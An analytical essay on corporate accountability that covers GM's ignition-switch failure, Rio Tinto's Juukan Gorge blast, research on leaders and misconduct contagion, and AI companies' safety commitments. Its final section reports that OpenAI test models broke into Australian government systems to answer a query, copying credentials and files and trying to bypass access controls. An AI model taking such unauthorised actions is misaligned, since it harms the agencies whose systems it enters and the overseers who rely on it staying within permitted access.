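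The Vindicator's *Valukas’ GM faulty ignition switch report released* describes what staff called the "GM nod", in which everyone in a meeting agreed to a plan, then left the room and did nothing, and the "GM salute", in which people crossed their arms and pointed at others. "No single person owned any decision," Valukas wrote, in a passage quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2014), and the committees rarely kept minutes. As in Falk and colleagues' groups, each person who gave the nod could assume that the outcome did not depend on them. But the players in Bonn knew that harm would follow, and the GM staff may not have.

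In 2006 DeGiorgio authorised a stronger switch without changing its part number. Investigators spent years wondering why older and newer Cobalts had such different accident figures when the switch was apparently the same. When they asked him, he said he had never changed it. Others at GM were also slow to act. Staff began to notice in 2007 that airbags were failing to inflate, and people outside GM connected this with the switch the same year. By 2011 GM's outside lawyers were warning that a court might punish the company for the delay. The investigators learned of the change only in 2013, after an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer took some switches apart, and GM took another ten months to order a recall.

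Fortune (2014) presented this as an example of the damage one man can do. DeGiorgio made the original mistake and later misled his colleagues. But if the committees had recognised the danger in 2005, GM could have recalled the cars before he hid anything. His silence about the part number mattered so much because everyone relied on that number and, for years, nobody compared the switches.

Mary Barra became chief executive of GM in January 2014 and apologised to the families at a congressional hearing that April. In June she told staff that she never wanted them to forget what had happened, according to Pro Rhetoric's *A Fundamental Failure* (2014). DBusiness' *GM Receives ‘Brutally Tough’ and ‘Deeply Troubling’ Report* says that 15 people then lost their jobs, five more faced discipline, and GM created a new post for vehicle safety. GM also set up a compensation scheme.

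Barra said that Valukas had found no conspiracy and no evidence that any employee had traded safety against cost. This can be true even though committees debated the cost of a deadly defect, because their members didn't think they were discussing safety. Her statement about employees' intentions may reassure customers more than it should, if the company can weigh their lives against cost without any employee realising it.

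The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, did not accept that the engineers had simply misunderstood. In *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report*, it pointed out that GM had once fought and lost a court case over whether stalling was a safety defect. It also complained that Valukas had ignored 2,004 claims of death and injury in the recalled cars, which GM had reported to the regulator. In a letter to him, Center for Auto Safety (2014) called his work a "corporate defense against criminal charges". In September 2015 GM agreed to pay $900 million to settle a criminal case, and admitted that it had failed to tell the regulator about a potentially lethal defect. That admission concerned what GM knew from about 2012, so Valukas may still be right about the meetings in 2005.

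Valukas's team interviewed more than 230 witnesses and checked their accounts against the documents, so it could establish who received which warning and when, which no laboratory game could do. But the team already knew the outcome, so it could pick out the few documents that mattered from 41 million, while a committee member in 2005 saw them among many other complaints. The team also didn't compare GM with carmakers that had no such disaster, or study defects that GM's committees had dealt with promptly. Other carmakers may have had just as many committees and as much nodding. The inquiry shows that the committees failed to stop the harm, but it is weaker evidence that GM would have done better with fewer of them.

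### Rio Tinto: knowledge in the wrong department

On 24 May 2020 the mining company Rio Tinto blew up two ancient rock shelters at Juukan Gorge in Western Australia to extend an iron ore mine. People had been using one of them for about 46,000 years. The gorge is sacred to the Puutu Kunti Kurrama and Pinikura (PKKP) peoples, the traditional owners of the land.

*Never Again* (2020), the interim report of the Australian parliament's Joint Standing Committee on Northern Australia, states that Rio Tinto had four plans for extending the mine, only one of which required destroying the shelters. The company chose that one because it gave access to the most ore. The committee found no evidence that Rio Tinto had told the PKKP about the other three. In 2013 the state government permitted the destruction under a 1972 heritage law.

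Rio Tinto's permission required it to survey the site and save the objects in it, which is how the company discovered what it was about to destroy. In 2014 archaeologists working for it uncovered thousands of objects, including a 4,000-year-old belt of human hair that linked the site directly to the ancestors of today's owners. They described one shelter as having the "highest archaeological significance in Australia". Schwenkenbecher (2024), in *Are Corporations Like Psychopaths?*, argues that the main failure was that nobody at Rio Tinto then reconsidered the plan. Once the archaeologists had removed the objects, the company's systems listed the area as cleared, so the people planning the mine saw the archaeological work as finished, even though the archaeologists had seen a reason to stop.

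Rio Tinto's board later published its own review, quoted by Schwenkenbecher, which found that the department responsible for relations with traditional owners worked too separately from the mine planners, and that operating and senior staff lost knowledge of the shelters as managers came and went. Warnings from outside were also unlikely to succeed, because the PKKP's agreement with Rio Tinto stopped them from criticising its operations or using heritage laws without its consent.

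When the PKKP learned in the last days that the blast was near, they asked Rio Tinto to suspend or delay it. According to Schwenkenbecher, the company's own heritage staff asked for the loading of explosives to stop, and workers loaded more holes after that request arrived.

The chief executive, Jean-Sébastien Jacques, said that he had not known how important the shelters were until the day of the blast. The committee found this hard to believe, and wrote that if it was true, two of his senior colleagues had "facilitated a state of deliberate ignorance". Schwenkenbecher thinks Jacques may well not have known, but that this doesn't excuse the company. A person with an attention disorder can't choose to have a better brain, but a company can decide how information moves through it. If it leaves the people who understand the harm with no way to stop the work, it is responsible for the resulting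 confusion.

The two inquiries explained the same facts differently. According to RNZ's *Rio Tinto executives stripped of bonuses over destruction of Juukan Gorge* (2020), the board blamed poor decisions and flaws in systems, data sharing and relations with Indigenous people. The committee thought the board had not fully faced the problem. It saw a culture that put commercial gain first, not just a series of "unfortunate mistakes". A new reporting line can mend broken communication, but it does little if the people at the top of it still put commercial gain first.

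The four plans favour the committee's explanation of the original choice, because that choice can be explained without a missing message. The planners knew their plan would destroy the shelters, because they had to ask for permission to do it. The board's explanation better fits the years after 2014, when the company held information that might have changed an executive's mind but didn't reach the right people. Who writes an inquiry therefore affects which period gets more attention. In the foreword, the committee's chair noted that Rio Tinto had supplied evidence that was not always to its advantage, so outsiders could check some of the board's conclusions.

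Rio Tinto apologised to the PKKP without reservation and acknowledged that it should never have destroyed the shelters. In August 2020 the board cut Jacques's bonuses by A$4.9 million. Critics, including investors, thought this too lenient, and in September the company announced that he and two other executives would leave. The commercial damage was harder to see. The ore was worth $188 million, according to SBS's *Rio's heritage revamp after Juukan saga*, and high prices helped Rio Tinto achieve its best annual earnings since 2011 and pay a record dividend.

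The company also stopped further development around the gorge while it consulted the PKKP, began working with them to restore the site, and promised to modernise its agreements with traditional owners. The committee asked for more, including a permanent ban on mining there and an end to clauses that silence traditional owners, but it could only make recommendations. It also wondered how much of the activity after the blast would last once public attention moved on. Western Australia passed a new heritage law in 2021 but repealed it in 2023, partly because of objections from industry, and went back to an amended version of the law under which Rio Tinto had obtained its permission.

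## Evidence that leaders, colleagues and personal liability change what companies do

GM dismissed 15 people after its ignition-switch inquiry, and Rio Tinto parted with three executives after Juukan Gorge. Replacing people helps only if others with the same jobs, pay and competitors would have acted differently. An inquiry into one company can't show whether they would have, so economists have looked for cases where the people change but the incentives stay roughly the same.

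### Managers who change companies

Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, followed just over 500 top managers who had each spent at least three years at two or more large American companies between 1969 and 1999. If a company usually owes $35 for every $100 of its assets but owes $45 while a particular finance chief works there, the company's circumstances might explain the increase. If the finance chief's next company also owes more than usual during their time there, the finance chief becomes a likelier explanation.

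Bertrand and Schoar allowed for each company's usual behaviour, for changes that affected every company in a given year, and for differences in such things as size and profits. They then checked how much more of the variation they could explain if they also knew who the top managers were:

| What varied | Explained without the managers | Explained with them |
|---|---|---|
| Number of companies bought | 25% | 36% |
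| Profits compared with interest payments | 31% | 41% |
| Debt | 39% | 41% |
| Dividends | 65% | 72% |
| Return on assets | 72% | 77% |

Return on assets is a company's yearly profit as a percentage of what it owns. Managers a quarter of the way down the ranking were associated with returns about 3 percentage points higher than expected, and those a quarter of the way up from the bottom with returns about 3 points lower. Managers also seemed to take their habits with them to new companies. If a manager's first company carried one extra point of debt, the second tended to carry 0.4 points extra. When Bertrand and Schoar repeated the test as if the managers had joined their second company three years earlier, the link almost vanished, which suggests that the policies changed after the managers arrived.

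But companies don't hire managers at random. A board that has already decided to buy rivals will look for someone who has done it before. Bertrand and Schoar acknowledged this and said they were not trying to estimate managers' causal effect on companies.

Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, looked at chief executives who left for reasons unrelated to the company's plans. Their earlier summary of the research, *Managers Who Lack Style* (2011), covered 8,615 companies and counted death, ill health and, in some tests, ordinary retirement as such reasons. They found no unusual changes in growth, investment, debt or profitability after these departures. Policies did change unusually when the chief executive left for other reasons, and changed more when the company probably had many candidates to choose from. They take this as a sign that new leaders do make a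 difference, but one the board expects when it picks them. They found no evidence that managers carry a style from one employer to the next.

If this is right, a company that appoints a new chief executive after a scandal may well change, but the change will show outsiders as much about what the board wanted as about the new person.

In *Revisiting managerial "style"*, Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023) repeated the 2003 analysis and got mostly weaker results. They then randomly assigned managers to companies where they had never worked, and these invented careers explained company policy about as well as the real ones. One likely reason is that the method gives every manager an adjustable number for each policy. When that number covers only a few years at one company, it can fit a run of unusual years even if the manager had nothing to do with them. The gains in the table may therefore come largely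 from the method. Jarosiewicz and Ross add that style may be too complicated to show up in financial figures. That is possible, but then these figures can't be used as evidence for style either.

### When a chief executive dies

A chief executive's sudden death offers a cleaner test, because the board doesn't decide when it happens. In *Good and Bad CEOs* (2023, revised May 2026), Jenter, Matveyev and Roth found 449 chief executives of listed American companies who died in office between 1980 and 2012, 152 of whom died suddenly.

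Jenter and colleagues found that, after adjusting for market movements, share prices barely changed on average over the four days around a chief executive's sudden death. But in a tenth of cases the shares lost at least 13%, and in another tenth they gained at least 11%. Shares fell by an average of 5.9% after the death of a young founder and rose by an average of 7.0% after the death of an old one.

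A chief executive's death is sometimes good news for shareholders, which counts against the version of the profit view in which owners soon get rid of an executive who doesn't serve them. It also partly answers sceptics who say that the next candidate in line would have made the same choices, since investors evidently expected some successors to be very different.

The investors were often right. Over the next three years, companies whose shares had reacted worst were 8.5 percentage points more likely than similar companies to go bankrupt, close or lose their stock-market listing. Those whose shares had reacted best were 5.7 points less likely to. Average profitability hardly changed, but individual companies' return on assets changed by 1.3 percentage points more than usual.

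Jenter and colleagues found no unusual changes in performance after chief executives died following an illness, perhaps because the company had time to prepare. Fee and colleagues may have found nothing unusual because they studied only 109 deaths and grouped sudden and expected ones together. The two studies therefore conflict less than they appear to. Most changes of chief executive have little effect on a company's results, but a minority have a large one.

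Researchers can hold incentives more nearly constant by studying managers lower down a company. *Managers and Productivity in Retail* uses data from two large retail companies in which managers moved between shops while head office set the management practices. The managers still explained a large share of the differences in productivity between shops. In *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?*, Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned each manager to several teams in a laboratory. The managers made a large difference to how well the teams did, and people who wanted to be in charge did worse than managers chosen at random. Companies usually promote people who want promotion, which may be one reason why shareholders react well to so many deaths in office.

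All these studies measure money or output. They show that leaders differ in skill and business judgment. Leaders very likely differ in scruples too, but a company's accounts wouldn't show whether a chief executive who raised profits was more or less honest than the last one.

### Whether misconduct spreads between colleagues

There is better evidence about the honesty of ordinary employees, because regulators in some industries keep records on each of them. Stratton Oakmont, an American brokerage with a reputation for fraud, lost the right to trade, and many of its advisers found jobs elsewhere. Soon afterwards, some of their new colleagues began to commit similar frauds. This might mean that misconduct spreads between colleagues, that dishonest people apply to the same firms, or that those firms reward dishonesty.

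Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2018), in *Is Fraud Contagious?*, separated these explanations by studying mergers between firms of financial advisers. For example, a firm with offices in Atlanta and Boston might merge with another that has offices in both cities, and the two firms' offices in each city would combine. Suppose the advisers who join the Atlanta office have a history of misconduct and those who join the Boston office do not. Before the merger, the first firm's Atlanta and Boston advisers had the same employer and pay scheme, and none of them chose their new colleagues. If its Atlanta advisers then commit more misconduct than its Boston advisers, their new colleagues are the most likely reason.

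In *How One Bad Employee Can Corrupt a Whole Team*, Dimmock and Gerken (2018) report that financial advisers were 37% more likely to commit misconduct if their new colleagues had a history of it. The figure covers only customer complaints that ended in a settlement of at least $10,000 or a loss in arbitration. Dimmock and Gerken estimate that each case of misconduct leads to 0.59 further cases among colleagues, and suggest that bad behaviour is easier to pick up than good.

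The 2015 version of *Is Fraud Contagious?* covers 483 mergers. As a check, Dimmock and colleagues reassigned the advisers to random offices within their merged firms 5,000 times, and never got an effect even half as large as the real one. The result held when they compared offices of the same firm in the same county. It also held when they left out supervisors, so lax bosses do not seem to explain it. Colleagues of a similar age or the same ethnicity appeared to influence one another more, though this evidence was weaker.

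The effect is proportionally large, but misconduct is rare. In the three years after a merger, 1.8% of advisers committed misconduct, including 1.65% of those with no previous record of it and 15.2% of those with one. An adviser's own record was therefore a much better predictor than their colleagues were, although that record may itself reflect the influence of earlier colleagues.

Complaints are also an imperfect measure of offences. Customers may have complained more readily in offices where others had already done so, although the comparison within counties makes this less of a worry. The data also can't show how the influence works. New colleagues might teach an adviser which tricks are profitable, or simply make cheating seem normal. The difference matters to a company that wants to stop the cheating, because better checks would help with the tricks but might do little to change what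 advisers think is normal.

Either way, this is the strongest evidence that the people around an employee affect that employee's conduct when company-wide incentives stay the same. It also gives outsiders a reason to track where people go after a scandal. If a company dismisses its worst offenders and its competitors hire them, the industry may end up no more honest. American regulators already place extra requirements on firms that employ many people from brokerages with a disciplinary record.

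### Bankers and coin tosses

The effect of an office's culture is harder to isolate than the effect of who works there. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014), in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, tried to isolate it by reminding people of their jobs. They recruited 128 employees of a large international bank and asked a random half about their work, for example which bank employed them. The others answered questions about their leisure. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results. Each winning toss was worth about $20, so employees could earn up to about $200 by lying, but they were paid only if they did at least as well as a randomly chosen colleague.

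Bankers reported the results of their own coin tosses. Nobody could tell whether a particular banker had lied, but honest people should win about half the time. Bankers who had talked about leisure reported winning 51.6% of their tosses, and those who had talked about work reported 58.2%, according to Scientific American's *Banking Culture Primes People to Cheat*. People from other industries did not become less honest after thinking about their jobs. Cohn and colleagues concluded that the bank's culture weakened the norm of honesty, but warned in a summary published by the University of Zurich that they had not shown this to be true of banking in general.

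The difference is small in absolute terms, about 40 coin tosses, because only 61 bankers were in the group that talked about work. Collins (2022), in *Bankers are more honest than the rest of us*, points out that the other professionals reported winning 59.8% of the time when they had thought about leisure, more than the bankers reported under either condition. The same data could support a claim that bankers are honest in their spare time, but Collins thinks that this and the original finding are both noise. Stöckl (2015), in *Dishonest or professional behavior?*, suggests that the bankers who cheated were behaving as their profession requires, since the game rewarded them for outdoing a colleague.

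Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, repeated the experiment with 768 bankers, 620 in the Asia-Pacific region and 148 in the Middle East. Talking about work made no significant difference. In the larger group it raised the share of winning tosses by about one percentage point, compared with 6.6 points in the original study.

Cohn and colleagues replied that a bank with a bad record would be less likely to let researchers in (Ritter, 2019, *Maybe banking culture doesn't always make people dishonest*). They have a point, since the researchers they were answering approached 27 institutions, including 14 investment banks, and only two commercial banks agreed (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2019, *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation*). About 30% of the Asia-Pacific bankers also said they knew of research like this,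 though the reminder also made no significant difference to those who had never heard of it.

The reminder may not have worked in the Middle East. Rahwan and colleagues tested it with word puzzles that the bankers could complete with a banking term. When the 71 bankers who had talked about work were given a word ending in "ock" with its first two letters missing, only two wrote "stock" and 47 wrote "clock". But they worked in a commercial bank that did not deal in shares, so the puzzle may have been a poor test. In the Asia-Pacific group, the reminder passed this kind of check, and there was still no significant difference in cheating.

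The conflicting results support very few conclusions about banking as a whole. Perhaps one bank had a bad culture and two others did not, which would fit the individuals-and-culture view very well. But the original finding could also be a fluke, and only an experiment at banks with a history of scandal could distinguish the two explanations, but those banks refuse to take part. Collins adds that answering a few questions about work is a poor imitation of spending months among colleagues in a bank, so months there might change behaviour even though the questions did not. The result from Dimmock and colleagues deserves more weight because they observed years of real work.

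### Making named people answerable

Companies can promise to hire better people, and governments can change the consequences for those already there. The two best-known attempts to do this make individual managers legally accountable for failures in their part of a company.

In the United States, the responsible corporate officer doctrine allows courts to convict managers of crimes they neither committed nor knew about, mainly under laws on food and medicines. Prosecutors must show that the company broke the law and that the manager had the authority to prevent or correct the violation but did not. A manager's main defence is to have been powerless to prevent it. The Supreme Court set out the doctrine in 1943 and confirmed it in 1975, when it upheld the conviction of John Park, president of the supermarket chain Acme Markets. Inspectors had found rodents in an Acme warehouse, and Park said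 he had left the matter to subordinates he trusted. His fine was only $250.

The penalties can include prison. In 2010, eggs from an Iowa company made thousands of Americans ill with salmonella. The company's owner, Austin DeCoster, and his son Peter, who helped run it, pleaded guilty. Each received three months in prison, although the government accepted that it had no proof they knew the eggs were contaminated.

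Under the American doctrine, a manager can't escape responsibility by delegating a task, although players in Bartling and Fischbacher's game largely could. Thompson would probably agree in part, since he holds that avoidable ignorance is no excuse, but he might object to convicting a careful manager.

Britain's Senior Managers regime, which began in 2016 for banks and now covers most financial companies, requires more proof of personal fault. Regulators must approve each senior manager, who has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the company breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can punish them only if it shows that they did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Banks must also ask previous employers for references covering the last six years, which makes it harder for an adviser with a bad record to start again elsewhere.

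The written statements address the lack of ownership that Valukas described at GM. When the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, many could not use their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million, and in 2023 they fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not making sure the supplier was ready. Without a statement of responsibilities, the regulator would first have had to argue over whose job that was.

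Personal liability fits both main views of companies, because it changes what pays, as nablatheta advises, and holds particular people responsible, as Thompson wants. Suppose that skipping a safety test saves a company $2 million, and there is a 10% chance that a regulator finds out and fines it $10 million. The company expects to gain $1 million by skipping the test. But suppose also that the manager who signs the form would get a $40,000 bonus for meeting the deadline, and would lose $1 million in fines and future earnings if caught. The manager expects to lose $60,000 by skipping the test, so even a completely selfish manager will insist on it.

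Supporters of the profit view would point out that the company could raise the bonus to $150,000 and still make a profit. British rules stop a financial company from paying its manager's fine or insuring against it, but they don't stop it from offering higher pay for a risky job. The threat of prison is harder to offset with pay, because the company can't serve the manager's sentence.

Personal liability also still applies to managers who move on before the harm appears. By contrast, shareholders who had not owned GM in 2005 paid part of its 2015 fine. But liability may make it riskier to admit honest mistakes. A manager who writes "I should have checked" is supplying evidence against themselves, so fewer named people will apologise, and those who do will give up more by doing so.

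Few researchers have measured whether any of this improves conduct. American prosecutors use the officer doctrine so rarely that any effect would be hard to detect. When the Bank of England's regulator reviewed the Senior Managers regime in 2020, a large majority of the firms it surveyed thought behaviour had improved. That is weak evidence, because the firms were reporting on themselves to their supervisor. In July 2025 the British government said it wanted to halve the burden of the regime, though there was little evidence about which parts of it work.

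The best measurement of how personal liability changes what companies do comes from nineteenth-century banks. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, studied New England between 1867 and 1880, when bank managers could lose their own wealth if the bank failed. New laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only in marriages made after the law passed, so managers who married later had less to lose. Their banks borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more money in the depression that followed 1873, although both groups faced the same market rules. Managers who married later may have differed in other ways, and losing the family savings is not the same as losing a licence to work in finance, but the study suggests that people run a company more carefully when they share in its losses.

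### How large the effects are

No study in this group changes leaders, colleagues, pay and competition in turn and measures the same conduct each time, so their effects can't be ranked fairly. The 72% of the variation in return on assets that Bertrand and Schoar explained without looking at managers reflects every lasting feature of a company, including its market, its culture and any managers who never left, so it isn't a measure of incentives.

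Estimates of leaders' effect on company performance have tended to shrink as methods improved. The gap of 6 percentage points in return on assets between a good and a poor manager comes from managers chosen by their boards, while leaders' sudden deaths add about 1.3 points to the usual changes in that return. This is still a lot of money for a large company, and the effect is much bigger at a few companies.

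Evidence on pay is mixed. Rahwan and colleagues cite research in which people hardly lied more when the reward for lying was larger. But a coin toss worth $14 isn't much like a salary that depends on commission, and economists have long argued that commissions encourage financial advisers to mislead their clients. The effect of competition is even harder to isolate, because rivals usually face it together. The example of the credit-rating agencies suggests that competition can matter more than differences between managers when enough of the revenue is at stake.

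Of 1,000 financial advisers who join an office with a clean history, perhaps 16 will commit misconduct over the next three years, compared with about 22 in an office with a bad history. Their colleagues account for the extra six. Commissions, competition and the advisers' own characters must account for most of the other 16, but Dimmock et al. compared people under the same pay scheme, so they could not say how many would commit misconduct on a fixed salary.

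## Safety commitments by AI companies: what was kept, changed and withdrawn

Knowing how often companies in general keep their promises helps in deciding how far to trust an AI company's. That rate is hard to measure because most corporate promises are too vague for anyone to prove they were broken. Targets for cutting greenhouse gases are an exception, since many name a figure and a year.

### How often companies keep their word

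Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, checked 1,041 companies that had set emissions targets ending in 2020. Of these, 633 had met their targets and 88 had missed them. The other 320 had stopped mentioning the target, so outsiders could not tell whether they had met it. Among companies with a known result, 88% had met their targets, but only 61% of the whole group were known to have done so.

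The companies' press coverage and environmental ratings improved when they announced the targets. The researchers found no significant reaction from investors, journalists or rating agencies when companies missed them. On the profit view, such a company should make generous promises and then stop mentioning them. Most companies met their targets, which counts against the simplest version of that view, although some targets were probably easy and the pandemic cut many companies' emissions in 2020.

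In 2023 the White House persuaded leading AI developers to sign voluntary commitments, such as testing their models before release and protecting them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored the companies on their public evidence of keeping these commitments. OpenAI came top with 83% and Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, took the top six places, all with at least 60%.

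These scores measure openness as well as conduct, so a company that guards its models carefully but never describes how would score badly on security. Apple signed a year after the first companies. The main criticism in the paper is that the commitments themselves were often too vague for anyone to say what would satisfy them. The White House also did not set up a way to monitor the companies or tell the public what they had done.

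Someone who knows nothing else about a company might therefore estimate about a 60% chance that it will demonstrably keep a promise with a figure and a date. A vague promise shouldn't be given a percentage, because even a complete record of the company's actions might not show whether the promise was kept.

### The promise Anthropic took back

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In the version that applied until early 2026, the company committed not to train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptably low, and to pause if its models' capabilities got ahead of its safeguards. Under this policy, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with tighter security and stronger protections against misuse for biological weapons, because it could not rule out that the model had reached one of the policy's thresholds.

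On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced this with a looser policy, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its board had approved:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Anthropic does not train or release the model | Anthropic delays if its leaders think both that it is ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe is significant |
| The strictest future safeguards | Anthropic requires them of itself | Anthropic mostly recommends them for the whole industry |
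| Plans for improving safety | Conditions for going further | Public goals, on which Anthropic grades its own progress |
| Reporting | Reports tied to particular models | A Risk Report every three to six months, sometimes with outside review |

Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. It added that its thresholds were hard to apply because tests often could not show whether a model had crossed one. It also said that governments had done less than it had hoped in 2023, and that no single company could provide some of the strictest safeguards.

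Critics replied that Anthropic had known it would have rivals when it made the promise. A promise to keep a safety limit unless rivals break it does not commit a company to much. The change also fitted Samin's complaint that whenever the leaders changed their minds, they became less cautious.

Anthropic announced the change and published the new text, whereas the 320 companies with forgotten emissions targets had simply stopped mentioning them. That openness is a point in Anthropic's favour, but it is not evidence of sacrifice, because dropping the promise made future models cheaper to develop. Anthropic withdrew the promise after 29 months, as the models were approaching the thresholds at which keeping it would have cost the most.

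The Risk Reports partly replace the old promise, so their quality matters. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the part of the first report on AI automating research. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of a catastrophe by this route was very low. METR agreed, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It wrote that the evidence Anthropic presented was inadequate, and that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on that evidence alone.

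Part of Anthropic's case rested on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the small sample and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also pointed out that AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree long before it could do all of the research itself. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response. As an outside reader, METR had found faults that Anthropic's staff had missed or let pass, but it had no power to make the company act differently.

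### The promise Anthropic kept

In the same week, Anthropic refused to give up a different limit. Its contract with the US Department of War, worth up to $200 million, did not allow the department to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that attack with no human involved. The department wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose and set a deadline of February 27. Amodei refused, and President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The department also labelled the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage.

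Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the label under the second law while it considered the case.

OpenAI's actions gave outsiders a rare indication of what another company would have done in the same position. Within hours of the deadline, it announced its own agreement with the department. OpenAI said the agreement ruled out the same uses, but critics pointed out that it also allowed the department to use the models for all lawful purposes. After several days of criticism, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI amended it.

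Anthropic and OpenAI received much the same request from the same customer, and their leaders gave different answers, so not every company would have refused as Anthropic did. The two companies' positions differed a little, because OpenAI stood to gain the customer Anthropic had just lost, while Anthropic would only have kept it.

The refusal also does well on the test of cost. The contract was worth less than 2% of Anthropic's yearly revenue at the time. The label was more dangerous, because other companies that sold to the military might have had to stop using Claude. Anthropic's finance chief told the court that the company could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026, and perhaps billions. The dispute also brought Anthropic a great deal of goodwill, and its app went to the top of Apple's American download chart. On the profit view, the refusal was an investment in reputation, but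 nobody could have known beforehand that the goodwill would be worth more than the government's business.

The two decisions look less inconsistent given what each promise restricted. The refusal limited what a customer could do with Claude but did not slow Anthropic's research, whereas a pause under the old scaling policy would have stopped Anthropic. The Fable 5 episode fits this pattern, since Anthropic gave up the secrecy but kept a limit on its customers' AI research. So far the company has defended limits on other people more firmly than limits on its own progress, though three cases are not many.

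### OpenAI and Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI's best-known early apology concerned its own staff. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing employees had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause, though Vox then published company documents bearing his signature that allowed it to take shares back. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, accepted blame for not catching the clause sooner. OpenAI released former employees from the terms. Hundreds of people could check this reversal by comparing the letters they received, and it made later criticism by former employees less risky.

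On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at the local school. OpenAI had banned the killer's ChatGPT account the previous June after its systems flagged conversations about gun violence. According to The Wall Street Journal, about a dozen employees discussed whether to tell the police, and some wanted to. OpenAI's leaders decided not to, because they did not think the conversations showed a credible and imminent plan to hurt anyone.

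OpenAI contacted the Canadian police after the shooting, but the public learned about the banned account from the newspaper ten days later. The company then told the Canadian government that it had lowered its threshold for reporting users to the police and would have reported this account under the new rules. It promised to consult mental health and behaviour experts on difficult cases, to give the Canadian police a direct contact, and to get better at recognising banned users who come back, since the killer had opened a second account. In April Altman wrote to the town that he was deeply sorry OpenAI had not alerted the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

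An OpenAI employee had looked at the account and wanted to act. This makes the case more like Thiokol, where managers overrode a warning, than the GM ignition switch, where the engineers did not think they were discussing safety. Individual judgement mattered both when the employee raised the alarm and when a leader set it aside. OpenAI's public statements described the company's threshold but not the people who had applied it.

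Outsiders cannot easily check whether the new threshold works. The police know how many reports they receive, but they do not see the accounts that OpenAI chose not to report. A small number of reports could mean that few users are dangerous or that the company is still cautious about reporting them. Too low a threshold would also do harm, because the police would visit people who were only writing fiction or venting.

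### OpenAI and the Australian websites

Within months, OpenAI apologised again for not telling the authorities about an incident. In June 2026, its models had got into Australian government websites "in ways they were not authorised to" during internal training and testing (OpenAI, *How we will do better for Australia*, 2026).

The most serious case involved Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI had asked an unreleased test model how much the government spent per person on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. When the model could not find the figures, it broke into a Medicare statistics service, ran commands, copied internal files and login credentials, and left its own files behind, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*. Models also used login details embedded in a public crime map to get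 system settings and logs from the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales. They used an exposed key to download survey totals from Victoria's health department. At a fourth agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, they tried to get round the access controls but seem to have downloaded only public material. OpenAI said the models took no records about individual patients or crimes.

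| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 18 | The model gets into the Medicare statistics |
| July | OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models |
| Mid-August | OpenAI finds the Australian activity while reviewing old training runs |
| September 10 | OpenAI tells the Medicare agency and Victoria's health department |
| September 18 | It tells the New South Wales crime bureau |
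| September 24 | It tells the Institute of Health and Welfare |
| September 28 | It publishes its apology |
| October 6 | Kwon apologises to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney |

Pearlman (2026) reported in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that the first notice of the breach went by email to a publicly listed address. Australians learned of the breach when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it in late September, and OpenAI apologised publicly only after that. Altman declined to attend the inquiry, where Kwon said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

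OpenAI gets some credit on the first test, whether a company acts before anyone exposes it. It found the breaches by searching its own records and told the agencies before any newspaper knew, but it waited about four weeks to tell the first agency and six to tell the last. It handled another episode worse. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* describes an incident of unintended AI behaviour that OpenAI discussed publicly only after Reuters had written about it.

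The delay is more troubling because OpenAI had apologised in April for keeping worrying information from the authorities in the Tumbler Ridge case, then took weeks to pass on the worrying information it had in August. The staff who review users' conversations probably have little to do with the staff who review training runs, so each group may have thought the other's lesson did not apply to it. Rio Tinto had a similar problem with its archaeologists and mine planners. If so, OpenAI learned to report dangerous users sooner, but not other dangers. Pearlman's account of the hearing doesn't identify who decided to wait or who chose the email address, so outsiders can't tell whether the problem was one slow manager or a gap between departments.

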